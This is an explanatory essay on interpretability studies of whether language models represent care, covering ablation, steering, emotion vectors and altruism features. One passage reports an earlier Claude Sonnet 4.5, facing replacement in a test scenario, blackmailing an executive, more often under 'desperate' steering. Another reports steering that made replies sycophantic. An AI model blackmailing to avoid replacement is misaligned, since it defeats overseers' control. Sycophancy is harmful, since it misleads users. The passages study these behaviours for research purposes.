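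Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping care separate from politeness, medical knowledge or skill at writing sad scenes. A considerate reply to someone with chest pain requires recognising an emergency, knowing what to do and explaining it clearly. Those abilities may be enough to produce the reply without a separate care component. I think this is the most serious reason to doubt that one exists.

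Language models may develop separate circuits even though training doesn't reward separation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, note that brains may specialise partly to save energy by using only a few neurons for each task. Language models don't face this pressure, but the team found that they specialise anyway.

### Functions that researchers have already localised

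Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity in response to sentences with activity in response to lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) applied this method, called a functional localiser, to language models. Removing the units identified this way impaired the models' language.

The size of the lesion matters because a large enough one harms nearly everything, even if the units are chosen at random. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the top 0.5% of units for grammatical agreement lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, but removing a random 5% lowered it by almost as much, 12.72%.

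Han and colleagues looked beyond language, testing six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task they wrote minimal pairs, which are pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different correct answers. In one social pair, somebody either takes credit for another person's work or helps with a flat tyre, and the model has to predict anger or gratitude.

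The team then estimated how much each neuron contributed to choosing the right answer. Their method, attribution patching, approximates the effect of copying a neuron's activation from one version of the problem into the other:

estimated effect = (a₂ − a₁) × g

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations in the two versions, and g is how much the model's preference between the two answers changes per unit of activation. For example, if a₁ is 2, a₂ is 5 and g is −0.4, replacing a₁ with a₂ in the first version should shift the preference by −1.2. The approximation is quick enough to apply to every neuron at once.

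On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their most important neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The team tested the estimates by disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measuring accuracy on all the other tasks.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
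| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These results make it more plausible that a model could have a localised component for care. But social reasoning had the smallest effect within its own domain. It also differs from care, since a con artist has to predict gratitude and anger as accurately as a friend does, without caring about the person.

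Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, has proved harder to localise with other methods. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, borrowed a localiser that compares stories about a person's outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph. They removed the 1% of units it ranked highest, the 1% it ranked lowest, or a random 1%. Removing the highest-ranked units did not harm theory of mind significantly more than removing the lowest-ranked or random ones. Removing units found with arithmetic problems harmed theory of mind more.

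Han and colleagues may have succeeded where Jamaa and colleagues failed because they used a different selection method. Jamaa and colleagues chose units that were active during the task, but such units may not be necessary for it. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models and tests, and the theory-of-mind localiser had only ten stories of each kind.

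Researchers can also find parts that are necessary for a function but not specific to it. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) impaired a model's theory of mind by changing as little as 0.001% of its parameters. In one Llama model, average accuracy fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. The team had tried to exclude parameters important for language in general, but the changes also made most of the tested models worse at repeating text and answering general-knowledge questions. Many of the parameters help the models track where words are in a text.

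These parameters resemble the Atari transistors that looked specific to Donkey Kong in Jonas and Kording's experiment. A story about who moved the chocolate while someone was out of the room depends on the order of events, so a model that lost track of positions in the text would do badly on it. Han and colleagues had a better chance of noticing when neurons only looked specific to one task, because they tested 2,070 combinations of one task's neurons with another task's questions.

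Lesions and steering can also lead to different conclusions about the same function. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to give models something like aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The researchers searched for sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose removal would make a model retell Cinderella like a patient with aphasia. Their targets included the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia and the fluent but incoherent speech of Wernicke's.

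The researchers found suitable lesions in most cases, but the type of aphasia seldom carried over to other prompts. A classifier detected the intended type in only 1 of 139 answers that lesioned models gave to new prompts, compared with 67 of 153 when they steered the same models. With enough heads to choose from, a search can find a set that produces the desired effect on one story. For the same reason, finding a set of heads whose removal makes one reply less considerate would be weak evidence of a care circuit.

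### Designing the experiment

A test for care needs tasks that separate regard for the user from warm or emotional language. Comforting a distressed user involves both. A sad story uses emotional language but needn't benefit the reader. Safety advice, such as "Never run a petrol generator in a garage", protects the user without warmth. Faking kindness to sell someone an unsuitable product uses warm language but puts the seller's interests first.

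The experiment starts with pairs of contrast prompts, which should differ in whether the reply gives weight to the user's welfare and in as little else as possible. In one pair, a user asks about an extended warranty. One reply explains that it is poor value, and the other, equally friendly, recommends it for the commission. In another pair, a user asks how to start a generator in a garage. One reply warns about the fumes, and the other gives accurate instructions without the warning. The second pair helps to separate care from honesty, because neither reply contains a false statement. Several hundred pairs on varied topics would be better than a few dozen about illness and grief.

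Next, the researchers subtract the average activations for the inconsiderate replies from the average for the considerate ones, which gives a candidate direction at each layer. They should choose the layer using some of the pairs and test that layer's direction on the rest, because results can look better on the examples used to make the choice. In a representative model from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), the neurons that seemed most selective for a concept scored about 6 on a measure of selectivity with the examples used to choose them, but only about 2 with new ones.

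Suppose this procedure yields direction A, and another team finds direction B by contrasting comforting messages with neutral ones. The table gives invented activations along each direction during the four tasks.

| Task (invented data) | User's welfare comes first? | Emotional language? | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a user | Yes | Yes | 8 | 9 |
| Writing a sad story | No | Yes | 2 | 8 |
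| Giving plain safety advice | Yes | No | 7 | 1 |
| Faking kindness to sell | No | Yes | 1 | 8 |

Direction B looks slightly better than direction A when judged only on comforting. The other tasks show that B tracks emotional language, while A tracks regard for the user.

The researchers then ablate each direction, and a random direction as a control. Judges score whether the comfort would help, whether the story is sad, whether the advice identifies the danger, and whether the sales pitch is convincing.

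| Successful replies (invented data) | Intact model | A removed | B removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a user | 90% | 45% | 50% | 88% |
| Writing a sad story | 85% | 83% | 40% | 84% |
| Giving plain safety advice | 95% | 60% | 94% | 94% |
| Faking kindness to sell | 80% | 79% | 35% | 79% |

Removing component A harms the model's safety advice but not its sad stories, and removing component B does the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation. The researchers should also test arithmetic, grammar and factual recall. If removing A harmed those too, A would look more like a part the model needs for many tasks than a care component.

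Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce caring behaviour, and the sales task is especially useful for this. Suppose 5% of the intact model's pitches admit that the product doesn't suit the buyer. If adding A raises this to 55%, A changes whose interests the reply serves. If adding B makes the pitches warmer but leaves the figure at 5%, B changes only the tone.

The researchers need to measure the strength of the push in comparable units. Wu, Zhao and Chen studied five models of different sizes and found that the same raw setting could amount to anything from 12% to 27% of the normal length of the activation vector. With raw units and a fixed layer, larger models seemed easier to steer. With more careful measurement, the trend was no longer significant. They recommend setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

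h′ = h + c‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, v is a direction of length one and c is the chosen fraction. If c is 0.2, the push has length 10 in a model where ‖h‖ is 50, and length 40 in a model where ‖h‖ is 200. Wu, Zhao and Chen also found that steering worked best at low to moderate strengths, so researchers should try a range. Pushes of the same strength in random directions should have no such effect.

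The last step is to test A on recipients who were absent from the contrast prompts, such as a child, a user writing in another language, someone who has been rude, or a neighbour the user mentions who isn't in the conversation. Suppose adding A raises the rate of considerate replies by 40 percentage points for ordinary users and 35 for children, but only 3 for rude users. A would then promote kindness to pleasant people, which is narrower than care.

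### Ways to be misled

Even in a well-designed experiment, a model's response to emotional vocabulary can be mistaken for care. One way to check for this is to test a weaker model. Han and colleagues used GPT-2, which represents the meanings of social and physical words but does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the finer divisions in the stronger models. A study of care could likewise search for direction A in a model that represents the meanings of sad and kind words but seldom gives considerate advice. Finding direction A there would suggest that it represents emotional vocabulary rather than care.

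The wording of an assigned character causes a similar problem. Contrasting "You are a compassionate nurse" with "You are an indifferent clerk" gives a direction that mixes compassion with hospitals, office work and playing a role. To separate wording from behaviour, researchers could describe one character coldly but have it help people, and describe another warmly but have it cheat them. A direction that responds to the adjectives would be active for the character who is described warmly but cheats people.

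Backup components can hide a real care circuit. Suppose either of two components can produce considerate replies. Removing one lowers the rate of considerate replies from 90% to 88%, and removing the other lowers it to 87%, but removing both lowers it to 40%. A researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. This is a realistic worry. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites earlier work that found models can lose most of their attention heads with little effect.

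An ablation that does impair a behaviour can be misleading too. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that researchers can impair a behaviour without finding all the units behind it, and that setting units to zero can cause damage unrelated to what they do. If a neuron's activation normally stays near 6, setting it to zero may put the rest of the model in a state that never occurred in training. Substituting an average value, or one from a contrasting prompt, is safer. Han and colleagues got similar results with all three methods, which makes their findings more convincing.

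Random controls matter just as much when researchers try to reverse damage. In the aphasia experiment, removing the matching aphasia direction from a model with a lesion stopped the aphasia-like output in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction also stopped it in 50 or 51. Removing the matching direction didn't repair the model either, since 52 of the resulting answers were garbled.

Steering can also change a model's output through a direction that plays no part in its ordinary replies. Researchers can check whether activation along the direction varies without steering, and whether removing the direction makes ordinary replies less considerate. If activation ranges from 0 to 8 in unsteered conversations and steering works only at 40, the result provides little evidence about how the model normally produces considerate replies.

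Some successful steering may do little more than make certain words more likely. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested 24 pairs of simple categories on five models. Steering worked best when the model's output stage could already decode the right answer from an earlier layer's activations. A direction that works this way could make "sorry" and "take care" more likely without improving the advice. Billa's tests had one-word answers, so this might matter less for longer replies. It is still a good reason to judge steering by whether the model warns about the generator rather than by how kind it sounds.

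Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that even when steering works on average, it often has no effect on individual prompts, or the opposite of the intended one. An average gain of 20 points could mean that half the replies improved by 50 and half got worse by 10. Braun compared 36 behaviours in one Llama model and found steering more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before they steer. If the warranty and generator pairs give very different directions, "care" may be several things in the model.

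A failed attempt to steer is weak evidence that a model has no care component. Billa found that a more flexible probe could read some concepts at a middle layer, but adding a simple direction there had no effect. Steering the same concepts worked at later layers. Care might also take a form that no single direction captures, in which case the subtraction method would not find it at any layer.

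## Do language models represent care for the person they are answering?

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study so far of emotion inside a widely used language model. In it, researchers at Anthropic examined the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that one direction, the "loving" vector, becomes more active just before the model replies, whatever mood the user is in. The study is hard to interpret because a direction that responds to warm language is easily mistaken for one that represents regard for the user.

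The team use the term "functional emotions" to mean that the model behaves somewhat as a person with an emotion would, and that its internal representation of the emotion contributes to the behaviour. They do not claim that the model feels love. For care, it matters whether the "loving" vector affects how much the user's welfare influences a reply, or only how warm the reply sounds.

### How the team made the vectors

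The team listed 171 emotion words, including "loving", "compassionate", "empathetic" and "kind". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's dog that keeps getting into the garden. The team told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what a character did, said or thought.

The team then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each vector is a difference between two averages:

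emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average across all emotions

The team used the same topics for every emotion, so the subtraction removed most of the topics' effect. To remove other unrelated content, they collected dialogues with no emotional content and found the main directions along which activations varied, keeping enough to account for half of the variation. They then subtracted the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. For example, suppose the "loving" vector is (2, 1), and the second number in the activations rises with sentence length in the neutral dialogues. The cleaned vector is (2, 0), which no longer responds to sentence length.

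The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user says all their pain has gone after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" vector is more active when the dose is 8,000 mg than when it is 1,000 mg, although the messages differ by only one digit and the user sounds happy in both.

The vectors also depend on what the model counts as loving. In one "loving" story, a father travels to all his daughter's Rubik's cube competitions and holds her water bottle. In another, a man mends a fence at his neighbour's request but leaves a board loose so that the dog can keep visiting him. Both men are affectionate, but the second ignores what his neighbour asked for.

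*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method cannot distinguish an emotion from the situations in which it usually occurs. The "loving" vector might represent scenes in which one character looks after another. Such a vector would still be interesting in a study of care, but the effects of steering with it would be harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that details of the settings may partly confound their vectors.

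The general arrangement of the vectors seems to be real. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories and a model that had no assistant training. The main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. But at least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens that carry no concept, so the passages that activate a vector most strongly are an unreliable guide to its meaning.

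### Just before the reply

The model receives the conversation as text, with a label before each speaker's turn. The colon after the label "Assistant" is the last token before the reply, so activations there can reflect what the model is about to write.

The team wrote eight messages for which it expected the mood of the reply to differ from the user's. One user had lost a job, another was ignoring chest pains, and a third had just learned that honey never spoils. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was substantially more active at the colon than at the end of the user's message.

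The team then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Vector values during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with values at the colon, but only 0.59 with values at the end of the user's message. The model therefore does more than echo the user's mood. However, these correlations cover many emotions, not just "loving", and come from only eight messages.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the rise in "loving" means the model is preparing a caring response. This is doubtful because "loving" rose both for someone ignoring chest pains and for someone sharing a fun fact about honey, who didn't need looking after. The rise may instead reflect a friendly tone, which would suit either reply.

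Longer transcripts also suggest that the "loving" vector tracks warmth. When a user asked about mixing cocaine and alcohol, the "afraid" vector was active during the warnings about heart attacks and strokes, and "desperate" was active when the reply recommended a helpline. When a user threatened suicide, "desperate" was active during the urgent appeals to get help, and "loving" during the sympathetic phrases. If Sonnet 4.5 represents concern for the user, the representation may be spread over several vectors. The team chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often these patterns occur.

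### Whose emotion, and for how long?

To respond to another person's distress, a model has to keep that person's emotional state separate from that of the character it is playing. The team tested this with dialogues that set the two speakers' emotions independently, pairing, for example, an excited human with a melancholy assistant.

The model had one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other person's emotion. The same vectors applied to both the human and the assistant, and the pattern was similar when the speakers were labelled "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model evidently tracks who is speaking, but the team found no representation reserved for the user or for the assistant.

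The vectors for the other person's emotion also influence how the model responds to that emotion. The team added vectors while the model replied to the message "Hi, Claude." The vector for a nervous speaker made the model itself sound nervous. The vector for a nervous *other* speaker made it tell the user not to worry and offer help, and the vector for an angry other speaker made it apologise.

These responses were not always caring, and several of the steered replies made little sense. The vector for a frightened other speaker was most similar to the present speaker's vector for "valiant", which suits a protector, but it also resembled those for "trapped" and "afraid". The vector for a nervous other speaker was closest to those for "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated".

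For most emotions, vectors made from dialogues and vectors made from stories responded similarly to the same messages, but "loving" was one of the exceptions. The dialogues are much more like the model's ordinary conversations, so the results for "loving" might have been different if the team had used the dialogue vector instead of the story one.

The team also looked for an emotional state that lasts through a conversation, even when it isn't relevant to the next few words. They trained a classifier on generated texts in which characters showed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of new examples, depending on the type of text, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. But it was barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the generated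 texts.

A model can sound caring throughout a conversation without a lasting state, because it can use the earlier text each time it produces a token. A lasting state might also exist in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. But so far, researchers have found nothing in Sonnet 4.5 like the changes in a mouse's MPOA, which persist between encounters with pups.

### What assistant training changed

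The team compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which had only learned to predict text. They measured how closely the activations at the colon aligned with each vector, on a scale where 0 is no alignment and 1 is perfect alignment. Many of the test messages were emotionally difficult.

| Vector | Base model | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Compassionate | 0.030 | 0.039 |
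| Loving | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Kind | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 |

"Empathetic" had the highest value of all 171 vectors both before and after assistant training. A model trained only to predict text apparently already predicts that a character called "Assistant" will sound empathetic. This fits Byrnes's view that most of what current models do comes from imitating people's writing.

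Assistant training changed "brooding", "playful" and "spiteful" much more than "loving". The changes were very similar for neutral and difficult messages, with a correlation of 0.90, so training seems to have altered the model's general tone more than its response to distress. The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models.

One message came from a user who had stopped talking to most people and wanted the model not to object. "Loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both the base model and the trained model. The base model expressed concern but also said it was honoured by the user's trust, and proposed "maintaining our special connection". The trained model called the isolation a warning sign. Strong "loving" activity can therefore accompany either reply, and it doesn't explain why the trained model was franker.

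### Steering the model's preferences

The team listed 64 activities, from comforting someone who is struggling to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between them in pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Comforting someone scored 2,355 and the fraud scored 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

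Steering also shifted the model's preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised the activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across the 35 vectors the team tried, a vector's correlation with preference predicted its effect when added (r = 0.85).

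These results mostly concern how pleasant an activity seems, and a pleasant activity can be harmful. The team used a strength of 0.5, half the usual length of the activation vector. When they asked the model to describe the fraud with "blissful" added at 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 it described brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

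The base model rated defrauding elderly people above doing boring work, whereas the trained model ranked the fraud near the bottom of the list. Yet the "hostile" vector responded to the fraud about equally in both models, at 0.025 before assistant training and 0.021 after. Something other than a change in this vector must have made the trained model much less willing to help with fraud.

### Warmth can work against concern

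The clearest evidence on what the "loving" vector does comes from tests of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user believes their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely disagrees, suggests a test with a sealed and dated painting, and recommends talking to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, the model calls the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible" and suggests painting hopeful things. With "loving" subtracted at the same strength, it rejects the belief more bluntly and doesn't recommend talking to anyone.

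The reply with "loving" added is the warmest of the three and probably the worst for the user, since it encourages a belief that frightens them. A reply can evidently sound warm without showing concern for the user's welfare. But subtracting "loving" also removed a piece of helpful advice, so the vector may affect more than tone.

Perhaps the vector does include concern, but the push was too strong. The average value of "loving" before a reply was 0.033, so adding 0.1 raises it to about four times its usual level. Affection that strong might make the model less accurate, just as a doting parent may praise a bad drawing.

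The results for "happy" and "calm" make that explanation less likely. Neither emotion involves concern for anyone, yet both increased sycophancy, as "loving" did. The simplest explanation is that all three vectors make the model more pleasant and agreeable. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could add smaller amounts of the "loving" vector and check whether the model becomes more likely to warn users about dangers they haven't noticed.

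Vectors unrelated to care can also affect whether a model harms someone. In another test, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played an AI system at a fictional company and learned that the executive about to replace it was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, and none with the "calm" vector added at the same strength. Similarly, hunger makes some female mice attack pups, although the cells that drive hunger are not parenting cells.

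### Empathy directions in smaller models

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) uses a definition closer to concern, in which empathy in action means giving up some progress on a task to meet another person's need. In one scenario, the model is collecting coins when it sees someone being harassed.

The study used three open models: Phi-3, Qwen and Dolphin (a version of Llama without safety training). Other AI models wrote 50 pairs of texts about five scenarios. One text in each pair put human wellbeing first and the other put the task first. Cadile used 35 pairs to find a direction in each model and the other 15 to test it.

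At the best layer of each model, the direction separated empathic from non-empathic text almost perfectly. Cadile measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen empathic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-empathic one. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.00 for the three models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these scores. The test had only 30 texts, and Cadile also used them to choose the best layer. Random directions averaged 0.50, as expected, but their standard deviation was 0.24, compared with about 0.11 if the two kinds of text had not differed systematically. The larger spread suggests that the texts differed in many ways, so even a random direction often picked up some of the difference.

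Cadile removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the texts, and Phi-3's score stayed at 1.0, so the score did not depend simply on those words. It could still reflect a difference in style, because the writer of the non-empathic texts was told to treat everything in the scenario as variables to optimise.

The link to behaviour is weaker. Cadile compared texts' scores on the Phi-3 direction with human ratings of 12 texts and found a correlation of 0.71, but with so few texts the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.9. All 12 texts scored negative, with the most empathic scoring the least negative. Cadile suggests that the direction may measure a lack of focus on the task more than the presence of empathy.

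The directions in Qwen and Dolphin did not agree with these results, with correlations of −0.06 and 0.18 on the same 12 texts. Cadile attributes this to differences in how each model's activations are arranged. That would explain why a direction from one model does not work in another, but here each direction was used on activations from its own model. It seems more likely that at least some of the directions do not measure empathy reliably.

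Cadile reports that steering succeeded in 65.3% of trials for Qwen and 61.7% for Phi-3, and that both models stayed coherent in nearly all trials. Qwen interrupted its coin collecting to help the victim of harassment when Cadile added the direction, but noted the harassment and carried on when Cadile subtracted it. Dolphin succeeded in 94.4% of trials with the direction added, but produced empty or repetitive text with it subtracted. The paper doesn't define success, so it is unclear how often a trial would succeed by chance.

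Cadile suggests that safety training may have made Qwen more robust than Dolphin. The difference could also come from how strongly each model was steered, because Cadile used the same raw steering strengths in different models even though the natural gap between empathic and non-empathic texts varied enormously from model to model.

| Model and layer | Gap between the two kinds of text | Push of 10, as a multiple of the gap |
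|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 16 | 12.34 | 0.8 |
| Phi-3, layer 12 | 5.20 | 1.9 |
| Dolphin, layer 12 | 0.99 | 10.1 |

A push of 10 was therefore about 12 times as large for Dolphin as for Qwen, relative to the gap. This could explain why Dolphin was easy to push and easy to break, but not why it broke in only one direction.

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) tried to find where in a model to steer. They wrote 64 short prompts on empathy and negotiation, each with a suitable and an unsuitable next word. After a remark about floods destroying villages, for example, the reply "That's" could continue with "devastating" or "fine". Attribution patching, the method Han and colleagues used, pointed to layers 2 and 3 of Llama's 32 layers for empathy. The first few layers may matter here because the test compares words by how well they suit the emotion, while deciding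 what would help someone probably takes more steps.

The team then added a vector for supportive replies at the last 15 token positions. Three people rated the results from 1 to 5. For single replies, emotional quality averaged 3.50 with this localised steering, 2.61 when the team steered every layer and position, and 2.38 without steering. Each group had only 10 to 46 replies.

Results for longer conversations do not support the paper's suggestion that the effect builds over several turns. The share of positive replies rose from 33% in the comparison condition to about 78% with steering, but it was also about 78% when the team steered neither turn. None of the differences in human ratings of these conversations was statistically significant.

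Some of the failed replies sound warm but seem to show no concern for the person. When someone said they were sledding with their roommates, the steered model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector can push a model towards a behaviour regardless of whether the behaviour is appropriate.

Later studies also suggest that empathy has several components. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) made separate vectors for expressing emotion, showing understanding and asking about the other person's experience. A model could express emotion without doing the other two, and so sound warm without finding out what the person needs. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that probes could detect empathy directions, but steering with them shifted automated empathy scores only partially at best.

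### Do models have circuits for emotion?

None of these studies removed individual components and checked whether replies became less caring. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar for six basic emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust) in a small Llama model. They described 160 everyday situations, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told the model to respond with a particular emotion.

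The team found a direction for each emotion, then ranked neurons by how much they contributed to it. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by how strongly each unit of activation pushes towards the direction. Silencing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply lowered the emotion score, and silencing up to 128 made little further difference. Silencing a few attention heads had a similarly large effect.

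This is weaker evidence of necessity than it appears. The emotion score measures activation along the direction, and the team chose neurons because they contributed to that activation, so silencing them was almost bound to lower the score. A better test would be whether the model could still write an angry reply without them.

The evidence that the circuits are sufficient to produce emotional text is much stronger. When the team boosted them without telling the model which emotion to express, the model expressed the intended one in 99.65% of new test cases. Adding the emotion directions alone worked in 91.22%. The model clearly has components that can produce emotional text, but the six emotions do not include love or compassion, and the test did not measure whether the replies helped anyone.

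*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this work to models that process both images and text. Removing the attention heads it identified impaired emotion processing, while removing a comparable set of random heads had almost no effect. Some heads handled particular groups of emotions, but heads at a later stage handled all of them. If caring replies depend on similar shared heads, removing those heads would impair angry replies too.

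### How the evidence scores

The table applies the five tests to each set of results. The function is care in the first three rows and expressing emotion in the last.

| What the researchers studied | Recruitment | Necessity | Sufficiency | Selectivity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loving" vector in Sonnet 4.5 | Good, but also active when nobody needs care | Partial: subtracting it makes replies harsher | Good for warmth, doubtful for concern | Poor: also increases sycophancy | Rises for all eight messages; one model |
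| Empathy in action in three small models | Good on a small test | Partial: subtraction works in two models | Partial, with success undefined | Not tested | Poor: the models disagree on the same texts |
| Supportive replies in Llama | Early layers contribute most | Not tested | Partial for single replies | Poor: warmth appears where it doesn't fit | One model |
| Circuits for basic emotions | Good | Good in vision-language models, partly circular in Llama | Strong | Partial: some heads serve all emotions | Good for new situations, but no caring emotion |

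Cadile's scenarios come closest to testing concern, because the model has to give something up to help. To test whether the direction is specific to care, researchers could steer the model in a task where it has a reason to stop but nobody needs help, such as a game whose rules have changed. If adding the direction makes the model abandon that task too, the direction probably represents a weaker focus on the task, as the negative scores suggest.

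## What inside a model makes it share more or less?

Cadile's scenarios tested whether a model would give up progress on a task to help someone. Economic games measure a similar sacrifice in dollars. In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum of money, often $100, and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, so economists usually treat giving as a sign of altruism. People give about 28% on average.

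Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* to look for the features that make a model share. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The model gave 46.4% when the prompt described it only as a decision maker paired with another player.

That figure doesn't show that the model is more altruistic than most people. The model can't spend the money, so it loses nothing by giving it away, and its training text probably includes many discussions of how to split money fairly. The game is still useful because researchers can try to change the amount the model gives by altering its internals.

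### From one word to 2,048 features

The team wrote two prompts that differed in one word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave 49.1% on average when it was "generous" and 22.1% when it was "selfish". Most of this contrast comes from the word "selfish", which lowered the model's default giving by 24 points, while "generous" raised it by less than 3.

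The team calculated these averages by weighting the model's ten most likely answers by their probabilities. For example, if the model gave "50" a probability of 90% and "0" a probability of 10%, the average would be 45.

They then compared the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer:

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

Each SAE feature has a direction d of length one. The team scored each feature by how far δ extends along d, which is δ·d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations are (4, 1, 3) for "generous" and (1, 1, 7) for "selfish", so δ is (3, 0, −4). A feature with direction (0.8, 0, −0.6) scores 3 × 0.8 + (−4) × (−0.6) = 4.8, which is positive, so it points from selfish towards generous. A feature with direction (0, 0, 1) scores −4, so it points towards selfish.

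A high score could depend on the exact wording, so the team repeated the calculation with eight more pairs of prompts. Some changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, and others used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic" or rephrased the task slightly. The team kept a feature only if it was active in at least one prompt of every pair and its score had the same sign in all nine pairs. If the invented feature scored 4.8 on the original pair but −0.3 on the $20 pair, the team would discard it.

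They ranked the remaining features by the average size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and kept the top 2,048, or 0.024% of the roughly 8.4 million features across the model's 32 layers. The team chose this cut-off, so the percentage doesn't measure how many features the model's sharing depends on, although other cut-offs gave similar results.

All nine pairs told the model what kind of character to play and then asked it to divide money. The screen could therefore remove features that responded to one particular word, but not features that help the model follow this kind of instruction.

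### Swapping features between characters

The team used activation patching to test whether the features affect giving. They ran the "generous" prompt but replaced the features' activations with those from the "selfish" prompt. Giving fell from 49.1% to 30.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the average under the "selfish" prompt. Patching in the opposite direction gave similar results.

The team also asked what else the features do. They recorded which ones were active on 90 questions that need step-by-step reasoning, such as school maths problems, and on 90 that need a quicker judgement, such as whether a film review is positive. For each feature they calculated:

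D = (reasoning questions − intuitive questions) / (reasoning questions + intuitive questions)

A feature active on 30 reasoning questions and 10 intuitive ones has a D of 0.5. Of the 2,048 features, 983 were active often enough to rank. The team labelled the top third "System 2", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, and the bottom third "System 1", their term for fast, intuitive thinking.

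| Features replaced under the "generous" prompt | Average given | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | |
| All 2,048 | 30.5% | −18.6 |
| Reasoning and intuitive features together | 30.3% | −18.8 |
| Reasoning features only | 38.8% | −10.3 |
| Intuitive features only | 48.1% | −1.0 |

Replacing a random set of the unlabelled features, equal in number to the intuitive ones, lowered giving by about half a point. The intuitive features seem hardly more important than these random ones when replaced alone. But replacing the intuitive and reasoning features together lowered giving by 18.8 points, well above the 11.3-point sum of their separate effects. The intuitive features evidently matter more when the reasoning features change too, perhaps because each group can partly make up for a change in the other.

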